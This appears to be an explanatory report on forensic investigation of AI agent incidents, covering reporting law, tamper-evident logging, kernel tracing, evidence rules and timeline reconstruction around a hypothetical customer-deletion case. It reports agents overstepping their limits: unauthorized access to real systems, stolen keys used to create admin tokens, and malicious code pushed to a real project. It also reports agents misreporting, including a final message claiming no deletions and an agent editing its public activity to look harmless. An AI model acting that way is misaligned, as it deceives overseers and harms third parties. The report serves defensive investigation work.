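The main US state laws on AI incidents apply instead to companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

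New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Amendments had brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the law. The law has two tiers, and the most significant duties fall on "large frontier developers", according to Davis Polk. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the revenue threshold as $500 million.

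The reporting deadlines still differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). When Hochul first signed the New York bill in December 2025, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the final law works the same way, a slow investigation could delay the start of the 72 hours.

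| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

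Neither state law would require a report on the customer deletion, even if an investigator traced it to the model's training. The company did not develop the model, and the harm is far below the level these laws address.

### Technical standards

Standards could specify what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service.

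*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had reached the public comment stage. The planned publication dates are June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*) and May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). On that schedule, providers of Annex III systems would have about six months to adapt their harnesses before the logging duty starts. Another delay like the one that led to the Omnibus could leave them less time.

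### General wording as a strength or a gap

The argument for general wording is that it still applies when the technology changes. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Companies did not yet commonly run agents that write their own code. A fixed list of fields from that time would probably have resembled the one for biometric systems, which is useless for generated code. Steptoe describes the Act as technology-neutral and applicable to AI systems of any architecture. An authority could demand the recruitment firm's scripts under Article 12 without waiting for new legislation.

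*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs do not capture. This criticism concerns current practice more than the Article, and it depends on reading the Article's general wording as requiring more than companies now log.

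*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a stricter view, concluding that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The recruitment firm's list would include the deletion of applicants' records, but the firm would still have to decide whether to save the code behind each deletion.

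The Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. It did not change Article 12 to mention generated code. A statute can reasonably use general wording if a standard supplies the detail. If the finished standards do not require companies to save the code an agent executes, a company may not find out what "appropriate" traceability means until an authority asks for a script that the company did not save.

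## Making a record the agent cannot alter unnoticed

A log that meets every legal requirement is still weak evidence if the agent could have changed it. An agent that runs code can usually write to files on the machine where the code runs, so a generated script may be able to overwrite or delete the transcript if the harness keeps it in an ordinary file there. This can happen by accident, for instance when a script that cleans up a working directory deletes the transcript along with the temporary files.

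The harness should therefore send each new entry immediately to a store that the agent's account cannot change. Shah and Kathrotia assume such a store for their transfer records. They also assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the company running it does not rewrite the store.

A harness's record can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records showed the omission. The paper also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could verify without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but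 only the framework wrote to it.

A separate store protects entries only after the harness has written them. An investigator needs a record from another source, such as the operating system or the database, to check whether the entries are true and complete.

### Capture at the operating-system boundary

A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Logging these calls produces a record that does not depend on the harness. The most useful events for an investigator are processes starting and ending, files being opened or changed, and network connections.

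On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe before running them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record an agent's exchanges with its model alongside its effects on the machine. One probe attaches to the agent's encryption library and captures the unencrypted text of requests and replies. Others capture process starts, file openings and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks which process started which, so the system keeps only events from the agent and the programs it started.

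AgentSight then infers which reply led to which events from process ancestry, closeness in time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a filename that appears in both a reply and a system call.

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Extra time |
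|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The overhead averaged 2.9 percent. With only three repetitions, the differences between tasks may be partly noise, but the overhead is clearly small. Two later systems do more of the work inside the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks the links between processes and files in the kernel, and *AgentLoupe* (2026) keeps labels there that connect events to their causes.

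Kernel tracing has to be out of the agent's reach too, because a process with administrator rights could stop it. A company can run the agent in a restricted container, trace it from the host machine and immediately send the events elsewhere. If the scripts run in a container hosted by the model provider, the company has no access to that machine's kernel and depends on whatever the provider records.

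### Database and cloud logs

In the customer example, the kernel on the agent's machine would show a Python process connecting to the database server, but not the deletion, which happened on the server. The investigator needs the database's audit log to see the deletion. That log can record the account, the time, the client's address and the full text of each statement. Many databases do not log every statement unless an administrator turns this on, and the agent's account should not have permission to turn it off.

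A logged statement may still not identify the affected rows. The rule in "Delete every customer with no order since January" might select different customers in today's data than the 4,112 whose rows disappeared. This is another reason to save each row before deleting it.

Cloud providers keep audit logs of actions such as deleting a backup or changing a permission. The provider writes these logs, so neither the agent nor the harness can edit an entry. But providers often don't log reads and writes of individual files unless the customer asks them to, and those may be the events that matter.

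An investigator can match a database session to a script by comparing network ports. The database can log each client's address and port, and the kernel on the agent's machine can log which process used that port. This method doesn't work if the script connects through a connection pool (software that shares a few database connections among many programs). The harness can then attach the run's identifier to each session, although a script could supply the wrong identifier.

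### Tracing back from the deleted rows

These logs contain far more events than anyone can read in order. A provenance graph organizes the events by showing which process, file or network connection affected which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for agents, distinguishes logs, which show what happened, from graphs, which show what depended on what. Standard tools such as Linux Audit or Event Tracing for Windows can supply the raw events.

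Samuel King and Peter Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003) describes how to search such a graph. The investigator starts with a suspicious object and finds every event that could have affected it before the damage. The investigator then repeats the search for each process or file found, looking for whatever affected it earlier. Considering only earlier events removes many false leads. If a process read a file only after sending the deletion, that read cannot have caused the deletion.

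The search in the customer example might go like this:

1. At 02:14:07, a database session deleted 4,112 rows.
2. A Python process had opened that session at 02:14:05.
3. At 02:14:03, the process had read a script, several library files and a list of customer numbers.
4. The harness had written the script at 02:14:02.
5. The harness had received a reply from the model at 02:14:01.

Ordinary provenance graphs do not include database sessions, so the company would have to add them. The investigator would also need a separate search to find where the list of customer numbers in step 3 came from. If an earlier script produced the list, that script determined which customers were deleted, and the later script only sent the deletion. An investigator who stopped at the later script could blame the wrong model call.

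Step 5 leads to a problem known as dependency explosion. The harness is one long-lived process that receives many inputs and produces many outputs. The kernel cannot determine which input influenced which output, so the graph has to treat every input as a possible cause of every later output. If the same harness process had run for all 300 nights, with 40 model replies and 25 script results each night, the graph would connect the fatal script to about 19,500 inputs.

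One remedy is to divide a long-lived process into units of work and track each separately. A unit might be one request for a web server, or one model call and the resulting tool calls for an agent, which the harness's identifiers already mark. This would remove the other 299 nights from the graph, except for anything that reached this run through long-term memory. It would remove much less within the run, because each context includes most of what came before, and any of it could have influenced the model.

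A second approach is to follow the data. *ProTracer* (2016) alternates between logging events and tainting, which marks data from a particular source and tracks where the marks go. Tainting can show that a file's contents reached a script, but the marks are much less useful once text has passed through a language model, because any part of the context can affect any part of the output.

Other methods try to rank events by how suspicious they look. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes a system that learns which interactions are normal on a particular network and looks for unusual ones in 15-minute windows. *Minos* (2026) uses four cooperating AI agents to judge individual events while searching backward. On 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets, it reconstructed attacks more accurately than earlier methods and produced smaller graphs.

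These methods were built to find intruders, and the customer deletion might not look like an intrusion because the agent used its usual account, database and programming language. The agent's reading of an unfamiliar document might stand out, but a filter could just as easily treat it as routine and discard it. As with Agent-BOM, the graph should serve only as an index to the full set of events.

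### Hash chains and forward-secure keys

Someone with enough permissions can still edit any of these logs. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it lets a later reader detect the change. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the content of entry i, ‖ joins data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Changing entry 1,500 changes its hash and every hash after it.

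*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, uses this form of chain. Its checking tool recalculates the hashes from the beginning, reports the first mismatch, and distinguishes a missing sequence number from a broken link or altered content.

The chain can also survive the deletion of personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash covers a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, keeps the fingerprint and adds an entry recording the erasure. This would let the company in the customer example delete contexts after 90 days and still check the rest of its log.

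However, the formula contains no secret, so anyone able to replace the whole log could calculate new matching hashes. The chain also still verifies if the last entries are missing. To detect either change, the investigator needs evidence that whoever altered the log did not control.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed using keys that keep changing, in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In a simplified version, the logging machine and a separate trusted machine both start with a secret key, k₁. For each entry, the logging machine calculates a tag and then the next key:

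tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash, so calculating it requires the key. After each entry, the logging machine hashes the current key to make the next one, then erases the old key. If an attacker takes over the machine just before entry 3,000, the only key there is k₃₀₀₀. Hash functions cannot practically be reversed, so the attacker cannot work out the earlier keys or create valid MACs for the first 2,999 entries. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can calculate every key and check the MACs.

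This property is called forward security. It protects entries logged before the takeover, which often record how the takeover happened, but not entries logged afterwards. Outsiders must also trust whoever holds the first key, because that party could create valid tags for any entry.

### Merkle trees and outside anchoring

To prove a single early entry in a hash chain, a company has to connect it to the latest hash by supplying a fingerprint of every entry that followed. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach addressed this problem with a Merkle tree in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, called the root, depends on every entry.

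Suppose the company's log contains 1,048,576 entries. It would reach that size in about 250 nights if every night produced as many entries as the one with the deletion, which had about 4,200. Since 1,048,576 is 2 to the power of 20, the tree has 20 levels above the entries. To prove that the log contains a particular deletion, the company gives an auditor the entry, its position and 20 hashes. The auditor then:

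1. hashes the entry
2. joins the result to the first supplied hash, which belongs to the neighbouring entry, and hashes the two together
3. joins that result to the second supplied hash, which covers the neighbouring pair, and continues up the tree
4. compares the result after the twentieth supplied hash with the root.

If the hashes match, the entry is in the log. The proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. With a hash chain, the same proof could require a 32-byte hash for every later entry, or up to about 33.6 MB. Doubling the number of entries in the tree adds one hash to the proof. The auditor does not need to see any other customer's record.

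A similar proof can show that a later version of the log contains all of an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to agents' actions, cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

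All of this depends on the auditor having the right root. If the company stores the root next to the log, someone who can rewrite the log can also rewrite the root. Anchoring means placing the root, or the latest hash in a chain, somewhere outside the company's control. A timestamping service can sign it along with the time, or the company can publish it in a transparency log or on a blockchain. Only the hash has to leave the company, so the customer data stays private.

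*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) favours a blockchain but notes that timestamping services and transparency logs may offer similar protection under different trust assumptions. It warns that keeping a log within a company's own systems does not by itself remove the need to trust that company. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries on synthetic workloads, with a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event.

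How often a company anchors its log matters more than which service it uses, because an anchor protects only the entries made before it. With a daily anchor at 06:00, the record of a deletion at 02:14 would have no outside protection for almost four hours. Anchoring after each script would require 25 timestamps a night.

### False and missing entries

The 640-byte proof shows that a particular entry was in the log when the company anchored the root, but not that the entry is true. If the harness records a deletion as a merge, the log preserves the false entry.

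Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records during 28 runs. Half of the records omitted a model reply, and half included a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Reading the records carefully helped only a little. In a separate test with 115 altered records and their 115 originals, one language model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. When three people read each record, a majority flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals.

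Sequence numbers can reveal that somebody removed a numbered entry, but not that an event never received a number. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general form of this limit. In one possible history, an agent sends two approved emails. In another, it also sends a third, unapproved email that it does not log. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so no check of that log alone can establish that every email was approved. Signatures and anchors do not change this, since they cover only the entries the log received.

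Disproving such a claim is easier than confirming it. Suppose the company says that a person approved every bulk deletion. One bulk deletion in the database's audit log with no matching approval disproves this, as long as the approval log is complete. If the approval log for that hour is missing, investigators cannot tell whether the claim is true. To confirm the claim, the company would have to match every bulk deletion in the audit log to an approval.

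The source of an approval record also matters. In Zhao's example, an agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that grants permissions has no matching grant. The chat record shows only that the window logged a confirmation under that user's account. A stronger record would come from the permission server and specify the recipient and the attachment. For the customer agent, it would specify the operation and the records covered, so that nobody could mistake approval of a merge for approval of a deletion.

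Zhao also describes a case where a signed agent log lists three emails but the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. In the customer example, giving the agent its own database account would avoid that uncertainty.

Dai and colleagues built a second source of this kind. They placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the harness started processes and changed files. They compared these records with the harness's own, looking for entries that appeared in one but not the other. In 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. Apart from SWE-agent's genuine omissions, it flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

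The result depends heavily on those rules. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the last output of a run never goes back to the model. After the researchers allowed for this and other harmless differences, it flagged one unaltered record. A company would probably have to make similar adjustments for its own harness.

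Both recorders were needed. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before showing the result to the model, so the record of the model's traffic contained the same false result as the transcript. The process record still contained the test's exit status, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. The exit status would not reveal the customer deletion, so the database's audit log would be the better second source in that case.

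The company running the agent could also alter its own recorders. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched their own exactly. An investigator can make the same comparison only while the provider still has its copies.

### Chain of custody

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not where the first one came from. An engineer could export the audit log of a test database by mistake, hash it correctly and preserve it perfectly. The chain of custody is the documented history that connects a piece of evidence to its source. For the customer database's audit log, it would include:

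- the server and database that the log came from
- who exported it, when, and with which account and tool
- the hash of the exported file
- where the company stored it
- everyone who later received or opened it, and why.

Investigators should analyse a copy and leave the original export untouched. If an expert's copy has the same hash as the original, the expert's findings apply to the original too.

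### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

In a US federal court, whoever offers a log as evidence has to show that it is what they say it is. Two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, confirms the copy. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

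In the customer example, a database administrator could certify the audit log under Rule 902(13), and a forensic examiner could certify a copy of the server's disk under Rule 902(14). The harness's transcript would be harder to certify if engineers knew the harness sometimes dropped replies.

A certificate deals only with authenticity. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) notes that the other side can still argue that certified computer output is unreliable. The committee sees a possible gap for AI output, because Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods but does not clearly apply when someone presents AI output without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

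Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version published in August 2025, which covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. Most commenters on the wording thought that term was too broad. The committee's redraft covers only products of artificial intelligence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and adds a duty to notify the other side.

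The rule is not in force and may never be. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the redraft, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

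If a version took effect, it would probably matter more for the tools used to investigate an agent than for the agent's logs. A database audit log is not a product of AI, and a party would normally offer the generated script to show what ran, not as an expert opinion. A language model's conclusion that the "stale" line caused the deletion is much closer to expert testimony. AgentSight produces such conclusions because it uses a second model to explain suspicious events. Under the note to the redraft, courts should consider which records an AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

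The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. Under the draft, a party challenging a log would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The side offering the log would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A hash anchored on the night of the deletion would help show this, because it would establish that the log already existed in that form before the dispute began.

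## Preserving evidence and building a timeline in the first hours

A protected log contains only what the company chose to record. Other evidence of the customer deletion may survive for only minutes or hours in a machine's memory, in temporary files and on other companies' systems. The first people to respond usually want to stop the damage and restore the customer records, but doing either carelessly can destroy this evidence.

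The following order stops the agent while losing as little as possible:

1. Stop the agent from acting, by pausing it if that is safe.
2. Take a snapshot of the machine before shutting it down.
3. Copy whatever will disappear first, such as memory, containers and temporary files.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials, but keep a record of them.
5. Freeze the versions of the model, the instructions and the harness.
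6. Ask outside providers to keep their logs.

If several people are available, one of them can contact the providers while the others work on the machines.

### Pausing or killing the run

Suppose an alert about the missing customers reaches an engineer at 02:20, while the agent is still working. Killing the run stops it quickly and reliably, but the operating system then frees the memory its processes were using, and the harness may delete the container as well. Pausing the run also stops the processes but keeps them in memory. Most virtual machine software can pause a whole machine and save its memory and disk to files. Such a snapshot might include the context for the next model call, or a list of customer numbers that a script never wrote to disk.

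Pausing an agent doesn't stop work it has already handed to another system, such as a scheduled job or a queued email. It can also leave open a database transaction, which is a group of changes that become permanent only when the script commits them. If the script has deleted data but not yet committed the deletion, ending its database session undoes the deletion. The engineer should note the session's number and current statement, end that session, and pause everything else. A hosted container can expire during a pause, so the engineer should copy its files immediately.

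The engineer should pause the harness before disconnecting the machine from the network. If the harness is still running, the model receives a connection error and may write new code to get around it. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) warns that disconnecting can also trigger a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it detects that the machine is offline.

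Nobody should ask the live agent why it deleted the records. The question and the reply would become part of its context, and the agent might save them to its long-term memory.

### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea's guidelines (RFC 3227) recommend collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. Their example order is the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the list of running processes, temporary files, the disk, remote logs, the physical configuration and archived media. They advise working out the order separately for each system.

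For an agent, some remote records belong much nearer the top of the collection order, because a provider may delete them before anything on the company's own disk changes. The model server's KV cache is probably the most volatile evidence, but the company usually can't access it.

| Evidence | What destroys it | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the harness and running scripts | The end of the process | Snapshot of the paused machine |
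| Files in a hosted container | 20 minutes without use, for OpenAI's containers | Copy to the company's own storage |
| Temporary files and runtime logs | A restart or clean-up routine | Disk snapshot |
| The agent's long-term memory and working files | The next run | Disk snapshot, and a stop to the nightly schedule |
| Provider's copies of requests and responses | The provider's retention limit | Written request to keep them |
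| Transcripts, database logs and backups | The company's own deletion schedule | Suspension of that schedule |

Brezinski and Killalea also recommend collecting everything before analysing any of it. They advise keeping dated notes of every step and running collection tools from protected media, because someone may have altered the programs on the affected machine.

The company should suspend deletion for all of the agent's runs, since it does not yet know which ones matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the risk of choosing too early. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which staff discovered only while gathering records for an outside reviewer.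 Because the records still existed, Anthropic could then widen the search to about 481 million transcripts, where it found no further cases as serious.

### Credentials, versions and outside records

The company should disable the agent's database account rather than delete it, since deleting an account can make old log entries harder to interpret. Before disabling it, the company should save the account's permissions, open sessions and recent activity. The timeline should include when the account was disabled, because that explains any access errors that follow.

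Revoking known credentials may not be enough. During the events around the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that agents had used a stolen signing key to create new administrator tokens. Responders therefore also have to replace any key that a script could have read.

A company that rents its model cannot save a copy of it, but it can record the exact version, turn off automatic upgrades and ask the vendor how long that version will remain available. A company with its own model can preserve the weights, as OpenAI did when it moved the research model involved in the intrusion to restricted storage. Both should copy the standing instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents before anyone corrects them.

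The company should send requests to outside providers before it knows whether it needs their records, and each request should specify the accounts, the period and the types of record. Evidence can also be on services the company has no contract with. HiddenLayer, a security company, catalogued 547 objects in two public repositories that agents had used during the Hugging Face intrusion, and retrieved 510 of them. The objects included the agents' tools, command output and stolen files.

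### Restarting and rolling back

Restarting a system clears its memory and can delete files too. OpenClaw, for example, runs its log clean-up routine early in its start-up, so an investigator who restarts it a day or two after an incident to see whether it still works could erase the log of that incident. Brezinski and Killalea called returning a system to a known state the "easy option" in 2002, and it is even more tempting with an agent because a fresh container takes seconds to start.

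Restoring last night's backup over the live database would bring back the 4,112 customers, but it would overwrite the damaged tables and any legitimate changes made since the backup. The company should save the damaged database, restore the backup to a separate server, and copy back only the missing customer records. Restoring an earlier version of the agent's long-term memory could also remove the entry that led to the deletion.

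When OpenAI found signs of an intrusion into an internal software server on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage before rebuilding the server. If an agent counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, its provider may have to inform the authorities before altering it.

### The traces OpenClaw leaves on disk

After saving a disk, an investigator still has to know where to look. Gruber and Hilgert worked this out for OpenClaw in what they describe as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed it on a virtual machine and saved an image of the disk. They carried out known actions, including setting up the assistant and sending it requests, and saved a new image after each one.

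Software compared each image with the previous one and listed files that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, content or timestamp. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, leaving the changes made by each action. They also read OpenClaw's source code and checked the recovered data against what they had entered.

| Stage of the agent loop | Traces on disk | Limits |
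|---|---|---|
| A request arrives | Message text, time, attachments and, for some channels, the sender | Companion devices not studied |
| The harness assembles the context | Instruction files, memory notes and sometimes a list of files included | No copy of the assembled context |
| The model responds | Model version, token counts and any reasoning the provider returned | Often only a summary of the reasoning, or an encrypted version |
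| A tool runs | Tool name, arguments, result, error flag and, for some commands, exit status | Matching runtime logs kept for only 24 hours |
| The agent schedules or delegates work | Schedules, results and links between agents | Some delegation entries deleted after about an hour |

Investigators can recover the transcript of a deleted OpenClaw session because deletion renames the file and removes it from an index but leaves its contents on disk. They can also recover earlier versions of a memory file from the transcript if the agent read or edited the file with its tools. Changes a person made directly in a text editor would not appear there.

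The runtime logs and the transcript share identifiers for runs and tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. A faulty harness can produce the same pattern, as SWE-agent's missing replies showed, so the investigator should check the harness code before accusing anyone.

The study covered one operating system and excluded memory and network traffic, so it shows what an investigator can find on a saved disk but not what a live snapshot would add. It also did not test how long the traces last. The company in the customer example could use the same method on its own harness before an incident by saving the disk, running a harmless merge, saving the disk again and listing the differences.

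### The AI Security Institute's response

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced many of these decisions in July 2026. It was running seven models through hacking challenges on two simulated networks and had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team began reviewing the agent's activity. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

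AISI terminated all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Terminating the runs was reasonable, even if it lost some evidence held in memory, because an agent was trying to deceive real people. The agent had also left instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

The transcripts survived, and staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. The other models took none in 44 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs for Mythos 5. The number of runs is more informative than the number of actions because most of the 19 actions came from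 one agent's sustained attempt to get its code accepted.

AISI contained the activity quickly but was slow to detect it. The activity had begun on 25 July, and the technical report's timeline of the most serious run, reproduced in Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours. General network monitoring raised the alert because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk security tests and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

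Much of the evidence was outside AISI's machines. The agent had created GitHub accounts, emailed the project's maintainers and sent them files through a transfer service. After someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A copy of the GitHub page made after those edits would contain the edited text, so an investigator would also need GitHub's edit history. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. An investigator should export such material and its edit history before it is removed.

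The exact prompt for each run also mattered because, in some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Anyone who saved only a corrected version would miss that possible cause. Records of the original set-up are also useful for later experiments, such as the simulated replications in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

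### Joining the sources into one timeline

A timeline should start with links that do not depend on clocks, such as tool-call identifiers, script hashes and network ports. OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they might be investigating the same incident when they found the same stolen credentials, server name and outside account in their evidence.

The investigator then converts every time to UTC and corrects for clock error. Suppose the customer database's clock is three seconds slow. Its log records the deletion at 02:14:04, one second before the script connected to the database. A search for causes only among earlier events would then miss the connection that made the deletion possible.

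A request and its reply can reveal the error if both machines recorded them:

- The agent's machine sends the request at a₁ = 02:14:05.000.
- The database receives it at b₁ = 02:14:02.010.
- The database replies at b₂ = 02:14:02.020.
- The agent's machine receives the reply at a₂ = 02:14:05.030.

If the message took equally long in each direction, the database's clock error is:

((b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂)) / 2 = (−2.990 − 3.010) / 2 = −3.000 seconds

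The total network delay was 0.020 seconds, so unequal delays could change this result by at most 0.010 seconds. Adding three seconds to the logged time puts the deletion at 02:14:07. The investigator should also check the agent's clock against UTC and, because clock error can change, use measurements taken close to the incident.

If an entry has no timestamp, the investigator can estimate a time range from the entries that must have come before and after it, rather than invent an exact time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also reconstructed timestamps in its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

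Each link between timeline entries needs a confidence label. "Confirmed" could mean that the two entries share an identifier or hash, "probable" that their content and times match, and "possible" that only their times fit. OpenAI's timeline uses the phrase "first confirmed" for many events, since earlier ones may have happened that nobody has found.

For the customer example, suppose nobody saw the alert and the harness deleted the container when the run ended. The timeline might look like this:

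| Time (UTC) | Event | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:09:40–02:13:10 | A list of customer numbers appears in the working directory | Two directory listings in the transcript | **Gap:** no kernel log for this period |
| 02:14:01 | The model's reply arrives with the script | Transcript | Confirmed by call identifier |
| 02:14:03 | The script reads the list | Kernel log | Confirmed by process number |
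| 02:14:05 | The script connects to the database | Kernel and database logs | Confirmed by port |
| 02:14:07 | The database deletes 4,112 customers | Database audit log | Confirmed by session number |
| 02:31:20 | The agent's final message reports merges and no deletions | Transcript | **Contradiction:** the database log shows deletions |

Three other scripts ran during the gap, so each has a possible link to the list. If only one script's saved text contains a command to write a file with that name, that script's link becomes probable. A disk snapshot taken before the container disappeared might have included the file's creation time and narrowed the time range further.

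The contradiction is easier to resolve because the database log directly records the deletion, and the missing rows are consistent with it. The investigator should accept that the deletion happened but keep the model's final message in the timeline. The model may have misread ambiguous output from the script, which the investigator can check in the saved tool result.

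## Methods from polymorphic malware for finding related runs

The timeline covers one run, but the company in the customer example also needs to know whether its agent has deleted genuine customers at other times without anyone noticing. The agent wrote about 7,500 scripts over the 300 nights, and a subsidiary runs the same agent on its own customer database. Searching the archive for the hash of the script that sent the deletion would find only exact copies of that script.

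Antivirus analysts have faced a version of this problem since about 1990, when malicious programs began to look different in every copy. Their methods are useful for finding related agent runs, but agents differ from malware in ways that affect what an investigator should search for.

### From signatures to behaviour

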